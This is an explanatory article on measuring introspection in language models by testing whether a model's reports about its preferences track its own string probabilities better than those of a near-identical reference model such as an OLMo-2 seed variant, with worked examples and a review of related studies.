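# Measuring introspection in language models by comparison with a near-identical model

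## Why an accurate self-report is not yet evidence of introspection

In the everyday sense, introspection means finding out about one's own mind by looking inward. Philosophers say that people have *privileged access* to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a hungry person simply feels but everyone else has to infer from her face, her words or a physiological measurement. Researchers who study language models ask a more modest question, which is whether a model's answers about itself depend on anything particular to that model or only on what any similar model would also have learned. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) proposed a way to measure this.

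A researcher asks a language model which of two sentences it is more likely to produce, "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" or "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk". The model picks the one with "are", and the researcher confirms this by checking the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. A second model gives the same answer, which is also correct. But each model's answer fits the other model's probabilities just as well as its own. A person who had never seen either model could have given the same answer, knowing only that English plurals take "are" and that language models mostly write correct English. Neither self-report shows that the model has access to its own internal states, so measuring introspection requires more than checking whether self-reports are accurate.

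### Reading a sentence's probability off a model

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole sentence, its *string probability*, is the product of these values, each token taken in the context of the tokens before it. Such products become tiny, so researchers use logarithms and add:

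log P(sentence) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + log P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + …

In the example, the words "The keys to the cabinet" contribute the same amount to both sentences' log probabilities and cancel out in the comparison. The remaining difference comes from the verb and how well "on the desk" follows it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.03, and that the remaining words make no difference. The correct sentence is then ten times as likely as the other, a difference of about 2.3 in (natural) log probability. Another model might give 0.25 and 0.05, a ratio of five and a difference of about 1.6. The models differ only in how strongly they favor "are", and a bare choice between the sentences doesn't show that difference.

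A *prompt* is the text given to a model. A *base model* has been trained only on a large body of text. Developers train it further on instructions and suitable responses to make an *instruction-tuned* model, the kind that people chat with. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, and a number called the *random seed* fixes these chance choices. Two training runs with the same recipe and data but different seeds produce slightly different models, called *seed variants* of each other. *Correlation* measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (perfectly opposed).

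String probabilities are useful for testing introspection because they provide an exact record against which to check a model's report. Researchers who study the human mind have never had such a record. They cannot directly read how hungry a person is, for example. Anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and read its probabilities from the output layer. Song and colleagues used only open models because outsiders cannot get the necessary probabilities from most commercial models.

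### From asking speakers to asking models

Linguists have long relied on people's reports about their own language. In an *acceptability judgment*, a native speaker reads a sentence and says whether it sounds right, and the linguist treats the answer as evidence of rules the speaker follows but may not be able to state. Once language models became fluent, researchers began asking them the same questions. Dentella and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 for judgments on infrequent constructions and concluded that it lacked understanding even of common words. Roni Katzir asked ChatGPT to compare two English sentences and argued, partly on that basis, that such models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition.

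Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, objected that a prompt of this kind tests two abilities at once. The model's probabilities have to follow the grammatical rule, and the model has to report the outcome when asked. In their example, a researcher can feed in "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. She can also quote the phrase in a question about which word most likely comes next, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the answer. The two sets of probabilities would be identical if the model did the second task perfectly, but nothing guarantees that they will be.

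Hu and Levy tried this on six models, three versions of Flan-T5 with 80 million to 3 billion parameters and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tasks ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence, to choosing between "arrow" and "interview" as the thing an archer released, to picking the better of two sentences. With few exceptions, the direct probabilities did at least as well as the prompted answers. The item-by-item correlation between the two measurements weakened as the task moved away from next-word prediction and as the prompt became less like a direct measurement. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar does not prove that it lacks the grammatical generalization. They also warned that researchers were losing the access needed to check this, since OpenAI had just stopped outsiders from looking up arbitrary token probabilities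 in one of its GPT-3.5 models.

This was useful for studying introspection because it established that a model's answers can differ from its probabilities, so agreement between them cannot be taken for granted. But Hu and Levy compared each model's answers with that same model's probabilities. Even a perfect correlation would have left open whether the answers fitted some other model equally well.

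A string's probability is a limited guide to whether the string is grammatical. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was very improbable when he coined it, yet it is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain that a string's probability depends on both the message it conveys and whether it conveys that message grammatically. A likely message with an error can therefore be more probable than an unlikely message without one. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth mostly write about one moon. The usual remedy is to compare a *minimal pair*, two sentences that convey nearly the same message but differ in one grammatical point, so that the message has little effect on the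 comparison. The two sentences about the keys form such a pair. The effect of the message matters less when the model is asked which sentence it is more likely to produce, which is a question about probability itself, than when it is asked which sentence is grammatical. Song and colleagues used prompts of both kinds.

### Observers without inner access

Psychologists encountered the problem of accurate but uninformative self-reports in people decades earlier. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often explain their own judgments without consulting any memory of how they reached them. Instead, they judge what would plausibly have caused such a response, using theories they share with everybody around them. Their reports will sometimes be right because the shared theory happens to fit the case, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish introspection from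 theory. Comparing their reports with the answers of people who have only the theory can help.

An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made that comparison. Women read a long application file from a candidate for a job as a counselor in a crisis center. The experimenters varied five things about the case: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, as having superb academic credentials, as having spilled coffee during the interview and as having been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet the applicant. Each participant rated how much she liked the applicant and how intelligent, flexible and sympathetic to clients she thought the applicant would be. She then reported how far each factor had influenced each rating. Observers never saw the file. They answered general questions instead, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would influence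 how much they liked that person. Because the experimenters had varied the factors themselves, they could calculate the actual effects and correlate everything with everything else:

| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

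In the row for intelligence, the participants' reports correlated .94 with the actual effects, but the observers' predictions correlated .98, even though the observers had no access to the participants' minds. Seen alone, the .94 would have looked like evidence that the participants had excellent insight into their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that psychologists should stop equating awareness with a correct report and should instead require a report more accurate than an observer's. They applied the same standard to studies in which stockbrokers stated how heavily they weighed various facts about a company. They suggested that a broker's account of how his neighbor weighs those facts might predict the broker's own decisions just as well as his account of himself.

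The experiment is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest. Each coefficient rests on five averages, one per factor, and averaging over people removes the individual differences where private access would have shown up. Smith and Miller reanalyzed the data a year later and found clear evidence that the participants did have access to their mental processes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected to any inference from the similarity between participants' and observers' reports, calling such tests confounded. This objection weakens the claim that people lack access, because a person with perfect access and an observer with a good theory would also agree. It doesn't affect the more cautious point that a report an observer can match is no evidence for access.

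With better methods, people do describe their own decision-making more accurately than observers do. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between movies, that varied on nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The correlation averaged .80 for homes in one study and .57 for movies. Observers saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, so they were a much stronger comparison group than observers given only a one-line summary. Their correlations were still lower, by .17 for homes and .25 for movies.

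Even so, a participant may be more accurate than her observer only because she holds a theory about people like herself that the observer does not share. Nisbett and Wilson noted that an 18-year-old will explain better than a 40-year-old why a loud band improved a party, possibly because they belong to different subcultures. Morris and colleagues found practically no relationship between observers' accuracy and their demographic similarity to the participant. This is reassuring, but age and background are rough proxies for what goes on in someone's head, and no psychologist can recruit an observer whose upbringing matched the participant's in every detail.

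With language models, the outside observer can be a simple classifier. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own internal activations. The original researchers had interpreted success as introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the numerical codes of the input words, before the model had processed them. These classifiers predicted the labels as well as the model did or better, so the input alone contained the information needed for the task. In another version, they scrambled the labels so that these no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level reached by always guessing the more common label.

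### The measure and its four parts

A classifier of this kind can show what is predictable from the input, but it does not capture all the knowledge that two language models share after training on much the same text: grammar, facts about the world, and a fair idea of what language models tend to write. A model can use this *shared knowledge* to answer many questions about itself correctly, just as it could answer them about a similar model. The best observer would have all the shared knowledge and lack only what is particular to the model in question, and another model can come close to that. Song and colleagues therefore measure introspection by whether a model's reports predict its own string probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model.

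The measure requires two preferences from each model for the same pair of strings. The *direct preference* is the difference between the log probabilities the model assigns to the two strings, as calculated for the keys above. The *reported preference* is the one the model gives when prompted about the pair. The reported preferences of the model under test, the *target model*, are compared with its own direct preferences and with those of the other model.

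That other model is the *reference model*, and it replaces Nisbett and Wilson's observer. The more similar the two models are, the better the comparison. If the reference model had learned from different text, the target's reports could fit the target better merely because the models differ, like the 18-year-old and the 40-year-old at the party. Song and colleagues' closest comparisons use seed variants of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers trained several copies on the same data in different orders. These copies are about as close as anyone has come to the observer with an identical upbringing.

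The choice of test items also limits how much introspection the comparison can detect. The sentences about the keys are nearly useless here, since every competent model prefers "are" and reports that it does. A self-report can match its own model better than the reference model only on items where the two models' direct preferences differ, and the closer the reference model is to the target, the fewer such items there will be.

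Finally, the researcher computes a score by correlating the target's reported preferences across many items with its own direct preferences and with those of other models. Even without introspection, the target's reports should correlate better with its own preferences, because every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. The researcher therefore has to subtract the part of this advantage that similarity alone would produce. Any remaining advantage is the *same-model effect*. Song and colleagues found no such effect in the 21 open-weight models they tested.

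## The two readings: what the model's probabilities say and what the model says

For each pair of strings, Song and colleagues take two readings from a model, the direct preference (ΔDirect) and the reported preference (ΔMeta).

### From log probabilities to a direct preference

For two sentences S₁ and S₂, the direct preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

In Song and colleagues' experiment on grammar, S₁ is the grammatical sentence of the pair. In their experiment on word prediction, the model receives the beginning of a sentence, C, and two candidate words to follow it. The direct preference is then

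ΔDirect = log P(w₁ | C) − log P(w₂ | C)

where w₁ is the original word. The two definitions give the same number when two sentences differ only in their last word, because the shared beginning cancels. When they differ earlier, the sentence version also counts how well the later words fit each alternative. The two sentences about the keys show this, with invented log probabilities:

| Verb | "The keys to the cabinet" | The verb | "on the desk" | Whole sentence |
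|---|---|---|---|---|
| are | −19.0 | −1.2 | −6.1 | −26.3 |
| is | −19.0 | −3.5 | −6.4 | −28.9 |

ΔDirect for the sentences is −26.3 − (−28.9) = 2.6, so the model is about 13 times as likely to produce the sentence with "are" as the other sentence. Comparing only the verbs would give 2.3.

### From an answer to a reported preference

In a *forced-choice* prompt, the researcher shows the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asks for a number. She doesn't wait for the model to write one. She reads the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, and she does this twice, once with a prompt p₁ that lists S₁ first and once with a prompt p₂ that lists S₂ first:

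ΔMeta = ½ [(log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))]

Each inner bracket measures the preference for S₁, whichever number it carries.

Suppose that when the sentence with "are" is listed first, the model gives "1" a probability of 0.80 and "2" a probability of 0.10, with the rest going to other tokens. The preference for "are" is log(0.80/0.10) = 2.08. When the sentence with "is" is listed first, the model gives "1" a probability of 0.50 and "2" 0.40. The sentence with "are" is now number 2, so the preference for it is log(0.40/0.50) = −0.22. The model's most likely answer is "1" both times, so it picks a different sentence each time. Averaging the two values gives ΔMeta = 0.93, a moderate preference for "are" that a strong bias toward "1" had partly hidden.

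Averaging cancels the lean because it enters the two brackets with opposite signs. If the preference for S₁ is m and the lean toward "1" is b, the brackets equal m + b and m − b, and their average is m. This removes any constant lean toward the label "1" or the first place in the list, but it doesn't fully remove a lean whose strength changes with the order of the sentences.

The sign of either delta gives the direction of the preference, and its size gives the strength. Song and colleagues use both when they correlate the two readings across items. Here are six pairs with invented values, of which pair 1 is the keys:

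| Pair | ΔDirect | ΔMeta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The averages are 1.5 and 0.8. To get the correlation, the researcher subtracts each column's average from its values, multiplies the two differences for each pair and adds the products, which gives 5.00. She then divides by the square root of the product of the columns' summed squared differences, 20.16 and 3.66. The correlation is 5.00/8.59, or about .58. The signs agree on five of the six pairs, but the strengths agree only loosely. On pair 5, for example, the direct preference is strong and the reported one is close to zero.

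Doubling every ΔMeta or adding 1 to each would leave the correlation at .58, so a model doesn't have to report its preferences on the right scale. It also gets no credit for favoring the grammatical sentence in general, because its average preference doesn't affect the correlation. A model could choose the grammatical sentence every time under both methods and still have a correlation of zero. This is appropriate for measuring introspection, since a general preference for correct English is shared knowledge.

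### Fourteen ways to ask

Song and colleagues used eight prompts for grammar and six for word prediction. They differ in the form of the answer and in what the question is about:

| Format | Questions about English | Questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences, answer "1" or "2" | Which is better English? Which is grammatically correct? Which is more acceptable? | Which are you more likely to produce? Which are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce? |
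| One sentence at a time, answer "1" or "2" | Is it grammatical? Is it acceptable? | Would you produce it? |
| Word prediction, answer "1" or "2" | Which completed sentence is better English? Which word is the better continuation? | Which completed sentence are you more likely to produce? Which word are you more likely to produce? |
| Word prediction, answer with the word | Which word is likelier to come next? (two versions) | None |

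*Individual-judgment* prompts show one sentence at a time, and "1" and "2" stand for yes and no. The researcher computes log P("1") − log P("2") for each sentence, then subtracts the value for S₂ from the value for S₁ to get ΔMeta. If the two values are 3.0 and 2.2, ΔMeta is 0.8, even though the model would accept both sentences. The subtraction removes a general tendency to say yes, which Dentella and colleagues found in the models they prompted. Song and colleagues also reversed the meaning of "1" and "2" in these prompts. Hu and Levy found that every model that did better than chance was more accurate when comparing two sentences than when judging one alone.

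In the last row of the table, the researcher compares the probabilities of the two words themselves instead of using the numbers. One version puts the question first and the unfinished sentence last. A model could then ignore the question and continue the sentence. If it did, ΔMeta would be little more than ΔDirect measured again after some extra text, and agreement between the two would not be evidence of a report. A same-model effect that appeared only with this prompt would be suspect for the same reason. The other version puts the question after the unfinished sentence, so the model has to connect its answer to earlier text.

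### Whether an answer probability is a report

Reading the answer from the next-token probabilities assumes that the answer comes next. Instruction-tuned models often begin with "Sure" or decline to answer. If a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "1" 0.02 and "2" 0.01, comparing "1" with "2" uses only 3% of the total probability, and the model may still write "2" after "Sure".

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions and compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer the model wrote out. On survey questions about public issues, the two did not match 66.2% of the time for Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion one. Refusals explained part of the mismatch, but a considerable amount remained. On a test of general knowledge, the 7-billion model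 scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. Telling the models to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch without removing it.

To fix this, Song and colleagues added "My answer is" to the end of the prompt and read the probabilities after those words. This makes a number the natural next token, rather than a polite opening. But it also commits a model to answering when it might otherwise have refused or worked through the question first. Wording near the answer can also affect which answer the model favors. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question with the answer "C" in their instructions, the 70-billion-parameter model's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when they only told it to start with a letter.

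Wang and colleagues recommended inspecting the written answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) reached the same conclusion after varying the prompts in many ways. Written answers were more robust than first-token choices, except in one tested model, whose first tokens matched its text. Those models were older, and the mismatch was smaller in larger models, so it may be a smaller problem for the models Song and colleagues tested. Song's team defends its readings by pointing out that it used many prompts and that the models behaved as expected when prompted.

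Written answers would also have a drawback, because a written "1" shows which sentence the model chose but not how strongly the model favored it, and the correlation needs that strength. A researcher could recover it by sampling many answers and counting them, or by asking the model to write down a probability. ΔMeta is more sensitive than a single written answer, but a person who reads the reply can't see part of what it measures, so it is a report only in an extended sense.

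A prompt's wording can change what a researcher concludes from such readings. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked models whether their own answers were correct and measured the probability of "True" as the next token. The paper scored this signal by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On questions designed to expose common misconceptions, one small Qwen model's self-assessment scored 0.620 under a prompt that framed the task as an audit and 0.548 under the default prompt. A simple confidence measure based on the probability of the answer scored 0.611, so asking the model was better than this measure under the audit prompt but worse under the default one. Using many prompts, as Song and colleagues did, protects against conclusions that depend on a single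 wording.

### What string probability is the truth about

ΔDirect is the ground truth against which the researcher checks the model's report. It is correct by definition as a measure of which string the model is more likely to produce. Using it to measure what the model knows about grammar needs justification, because a string's probability also depends on its message.

Hu and colleagues supply that argument for minimal pairs. They assume that a writer has a message m in mind and usually expresses it grammatically, making an error with a small probability ε. For the grammatical string, they derive

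log P(S₁) ≈ log P(m)

and for its ungrammatical partner

log P(S₂) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

where A, which they treat as constant, allows for the number of possible errors and for other messages that might have produced the same faulty string. Subtracting removes the message:

ΔDirect ≈ −log ε − log A

The remaining difference comes from the error. If ε times A is 0.01, ΔDirect is about 4.6. The result depends on both sentences having the same likely message.

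Hu and colleagues' tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese largely fit the theory. Within pairs, differences in log probability correlated with differences in people's acceptability ratings, and models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of the English pairs. When they pooled the English sentences and tried to separate good from bad using probability alone, none of five scoring formulas scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. This supports using differences within pairs, as ΔDirect does, rather than probabilities of single sentences.

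Length and word frequency remain. Longer strings and rarer words lower a probability without making a sentence less acceptable to people. A standard correction subtracts the log probability that the words would have from their frequencies alone, u, from the model's log probability, p, and divides by the length, ℓ. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, let the data set the size of the correction:

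acceptability ∝ (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

The standard version fixes β at 1 and γ at 0. When both were fitted to people's ratings of 1,450 sentences, β was below 1 and γ was above 0 for every model, so the standard version overcorrects for both frequency and length. Larger models needed less correction for frequency because they predicted rare words better from context. For two of the models, the fitted formula's correlation with human ratings was up to .17 higher than the standard version's.

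This matters for introspection because word frequency affects some models' probabilities more than others'. Two models may agree completely about grammar and still differ in ΔDirect because rare words lower one model's probabilities more. A model's reports of what it is likely to produce should reflect this difference, but its answers to questions about grammar should not. Correcting for frequency would therefore make ΔDirect a better standard for judgments of grammar and a worse one for reports about the model itself. Minimal pairs reduce the problem, and for word prediction Song and colleagues matched the two candidates by the frequency of their dictionary forms. The actual word forms still differed in frequency in one set of random word sequences, and they believe this explains why the models' direct preferences leaned slightly toward the alternative word.

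Comparing sentences of different lengths requires a similar choice, between the total log probability and the average per token. Suppose a model gives a ten-token sentence a log probability of −30 and a twelve-token sentence −33.6. The shorter sentence is more probable as a whole, but the longer one has the better average, −2.8 against −3.0. Song and colleagues use the sum, which shows which sentence the model is more likely to produce. The choice affected Phalod's conclusions, since self-assessment often looked useful compared with the averaged probability and less so compared with the summed one.

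The probability a model assigns to a sentence also depends on the context. A chat model asked what it is "more likely to produce" might reasonably answer about conversations, where its probabilities could be different. Its report could then be right about conversations and still disagree with ΔDirect.

### Questions that are not about the model

Only five of the fourteen prompts are about what the model itself would produce (three of the eight on grammar and two of the six on word prediction). The other nine are about English. A model can properly answer a question about which sentence is grammatical from general knowledge, without using its own probabilities.

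Song and colleagues' main analysis averages the correlations over all prompts, which would dilute a same-model effect confined to the questions about the model. Suppose a model's answers to the three grammar questions about itself correlated more strongly with its own direct preferences than with another model's, by .08, and the other five questions showed no difference. The average difference would be only .03. In word prediction, an effect found in two of the six prompts would shrink to a third of its size in the average.

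One defense of the questions about English is that they ask for the same acceptability judgments linguists ask of speakers, and Song and colleagues wanted to know whether that practice works for models. It would work if a model answered questions about grammar by drawing on the probabilities that govern its writing. The failure to find a same-model effect with these questions is evidence against this, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model could report its probabilities when asked for them.

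The wording doesn't guarantee the intended reading either. A model might treat "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?" as asking which sentence is better, and it would still usually pick the grammatical one. High accuracy therefore shows that the model can handle the format, but not that it took the question to be about itself. Pairs in which the ungrammatical sentence is more probable would help separate the two readings. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones to test whether classifiers that read a model's internal activations detect grammaticality or only probability. Given such pairs, a model reporting its own likely output should choose the ungrammatical sentence when asked which it would produce and the grammatical one when asked which is correct. A model that chose the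 grammatical sentence both times would be answering both questions with a judgment about English.

A model may also lack the skill to answer. Hu and colleagues imagine one that never saw the word "grammatical" in training. It could have learned the same rules as any other model and still be unable to say which sentence follows them. Its ΔMeta would be mostly noise, and the correlation would be near zero however much access it had to its own states. Hu and Levy suggested that a few worked examples in the prompt might bring answers and probabilities closer together. Neither they nor Song and colleagues included any in their prompts.

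Other researchers have written questions that are more plainly about the model. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues argue in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) that current tests often fail to separate a model's knowledge of itself from its general knowledge of the world. In one task, the model has to predict, without reasoning step by step, the first, second or third word of the answer it would normally give to a question. In another, it predicts, in written numbers, the probabilities it will state for two actions after thinking through an ethical dilemma. Knowing grammar doesn't help with either task, though knowing how language models usually write might.

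## The reference model: how similar it must be, and what that leaves to detect

The comparison with a reference model can separate self-access from shared knowledge only if the reference model has the same knowledge as the target.

### Why a distant reference misleads

A model trained on a lot of text about cricket would give "six" a high probability after "The batter hit a", while one trained on a lot of text about baseball would give "homer" a higher probability. If neither model has any self-access, neither consults its probabilities when a researcher asks which word is likelier to come next. Each model's reports would still fit its own probabilities better than the other's, because the same training text shaped both its reports and its probabilities. The cricket model's reports would fit the probabilities of any other model trained on the same text just as well.

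Because every model resembles itself most, it is likely to have some advantage in predicting itself even without introspection, and Song and colleagues give this advantage more weight the closer the reference model is to the model being tested. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly holds that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because each has access to its own learned abstractions, and that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing.

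*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of reference model can matter. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what various patterns of internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B respond to. They scored each description by how well it predicted that activity on sample texts, as a correlation multiplied by 100. On one test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 when describing itself. Its advantage was 28.6 points over Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, which scored 21.1, but only 0.4 points over its immediate predecessor, Llama-3-8B, which scored 49.3. Li and colleagues suggest that similarity between two models' internal activity predicts how well one can describe the other. Part of Qwen's deficit may also be due to format, since it had to learn to convert Llama's activity to its own.

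Researchers still use distant references despite this problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behavior better than explanations written by models from other families, and took this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. With references that distant, ordinary similarity could explain some or all of the difference.

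Distance between the models can also hide self-access if the outside observer is better at the task. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behavior from a record of their past behavior, and Claude Sonnet 4 made the same predictions from the same record. Claude's predictions correlated .28 with the behavior, while the models' own predictions correlated .19. The models could still have some self-access, because Claude may just be more skilled at prediction. Song and colleagues avoid this problem because they use only the reference model's direct preferences, so it doesn't have to answer any questions.

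### Two measures of similarity

Song and colleagues judge how similar two models are in two ways. The first is a ladder of kinship, which runs from the most similar pairs to the least:

1. *Self*: the model paired with itself.
2. *Seed variant*: two seed variants of one model.
3. *Base/instruct*: a base model and its instruction-tuned version.
4. *Same family*: other models of one family, such as two sizes of Qwen-2.5.
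5. *Other*: everything else.

Each pair belongs to one category only, so two seed variants don't also count as members of the same family.

The ladder requires no measurement, but it is a guess about what makes models alike, and some of its categories are broad. "Same family" covers both Qwen-2.5's 32- and 72-billion-parameter models and its 1.5- and 72-billion-parameter models, which differ far more in size. The ladder may also place similar models too far apart. Models with very different architectures would probably fall under "other", but they can assign similar probabilities to words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained small models with three such architectures on the same text in the same order. From early in training, the models' log probabilities for words correlated at .93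 or higher, across architectures as well as seeds.

The second measure is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences, ΔDirect_A and ΔDirect_B, on the test items. Computing it doesn't require knowing how the models were built, and because it doesn't involve prompts, it doesn't depend on how well a model answers questions. A model's correlation with itself is exactly 1. When Song and colleagues compared the two measures on their grammar items, every category of pair except seed variants (p = .27) had a significantly lower correlation than a model has with itself.

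This correlation may be lower than the .93 for single words suggests. Michaelov and colleagues found that three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in word probabilities: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. ΔDirect subtracts one string's log probability from another's, which removes much of what the strings share and leaves more room for the models to differ.

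A correlation also ignores scale. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, point out that two models that predict words from frequency alone would correlate almost perfectly even if one favored common words much more strongly. They prefer a measure that compares the probabilities directly. Ignoring scale does little harm when testing introspection, because the correlation between reports and direct preferences ignores it too.

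### The OLMo-2 seed variants

The OLMo-2 seed variants that Song and colleagues used share their initial parameters and most of their training, although the researchers define seed variants as different random initializations of the same model. According to the documentation in the *OLMo* code repository of AI2, the institute that developed the models, all copies of a given size continue from the same checkpoint, a saved state of one long training run. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that run covered about 3.9 trillion tokens. AI2 then trained three copies on 50 billion more tokens of higher-quality text, each in a different order, so only the last 1.3% of their training differs by token count. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the shared run covered 5 trillion tokens. AI2 then trained three copies on another 100 billion, about 2% of their total, and a fourth on 300 billion.

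Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*) made the main released models by averaging the copies' parameters, to get the most out of the final stage. Song and colleagues included these averaged models in their comparisons. An averaged model may be an even closer reference than another seed variant. If three copies are equally far apart in their parameters, they form an equilateral triangle with the average at its center, which is 42% closer to each copy than the copies are to one another. But distance in parameters is only a rough guide to distance in probabilities.

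Models trained separately from the start are much less alike. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differ in starting parameters and data order. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between the finished models was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs also had sudden jumps in prediction error, and their accuracy fell outside the usual range, so training two models by the same recipe doesn't guarantee a close match. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the larger models in this collection became more alike again late in training, whereas the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The remaining differences were greatest on rare words and on content words such as nouns and verbs.

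*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that two random choices, data order and starting parameters, had about equal influence on how accurately models handled inputs unlike their training data. The OLMo-2 variants share their starting parameters and differ in data order only at the end of training. They are therefore very good controls for shared knowledge, but there are few differences between them for an introspecting model to report.

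### Other close relatives

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, put many kinds of related models on a single scale. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero for two models with identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. They estimated it from 10,000 texts, in bits per byte of text:

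| Pair of models | What they share | What differs | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | Starting parameters, data and order up to the earlier checkpoint | A little more training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Separately trained seed variants | Design, recipe and data | Starting parameters and data order | about 0.1 |
| Different sizes in one family | Recipe and data | Number of parameters | 0.15–1.7 |
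| Base model and fine-tuned version | The original training | Further training | 0.40 |
| Original and 8-bit copy | All training | Numerical precision | 0.44 |
| Random pair of the same model type | General design | Often data and further training | 0.95 |
| Random pair across types | Little by design | Almost everything | 2.2 |

The single values for the last four rows are medians. The order of the rows is only a rough guide, because the seed variants were 410-million-parameter models, while many of the other pairs involved quite different models. Surprisingly, though, an 8-bit copy, which stores the same parameters less precisely to save memory, was further from its original than the small seed variants were from each other.

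Neighboring checkpoints are the most similar models in the table, and they require no extra training if the developer has already saved them. AI2 released OLMo-2 checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. The researcher can also adjust how much the two models differ by choosing an earlier checkpoint. Kishino and colleagues found that late in training a model's parameters kept changing while its probabilities changed much less, so even a checkpoint from well before the end may be a close match. One drawback is that the later checkpoint has had more training, which could make it slightly better at predicting text or answering questions.

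*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) produced another close twin while studying what training on a document leaves behind in a model. It repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's training from AI2's own checkpoint, replacing some of the text with chosen documents and keeping the rest in its original position. The new model and the official one are closer in training than AI2's seed variants, and a researcher comparing them also knows what caused the difference between them. She could use sentences related to the inserted documents as test items, because the two models' preferences are most likely to differ on those.

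Lightly fine-tuned copies offer similar control. An *adapter* is a small set of extra parameters that a researcher trains while leaving the original model unchanged. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* used pairs of adapters with the same training data, settings and starting parameters, one built on an early checkpoint of another adapter and the other on a late checkpoint. The researchers kept pairs in which both models behaved very similarly but only the one built on the late checkpoint described its own decisions accurately. Such pairs could help test a measure of introspection, since the researcher knows beforehand which model gives accurate reports. They also show that two models can behave alike but report very differently, which is a good reason to judge similarity by direct preferences alone.

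Fine-tuning can change a model's probabilities as well as its reports, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their trained explainers are no longer quite the same models as their targets. A researcher who uses a fine-tuned copy as the reference therefore has to check how much its direct preferences have changed.

### Three possible outcomes

With a range of reference models from distant to close, Song and colleagues distinguish three patterns. The invented values below are correlations between one target model's reports and the direct preferences of each model in the first column:

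| Model predicted | Similarity to target (ρ) | Uninformative reports | Informative reports, no introspection | Same-model effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | .70 | .01 | .14 | .14 |
| Same family | .85 | −.01 | .17 | .17 |
| Base/instruct partner | .95 | .00 | .19 | .19 |
| Seed variant | .98 | .01 | .20 | .20 |
| Target itself | 1.00 | .00 | .20 | .25 |

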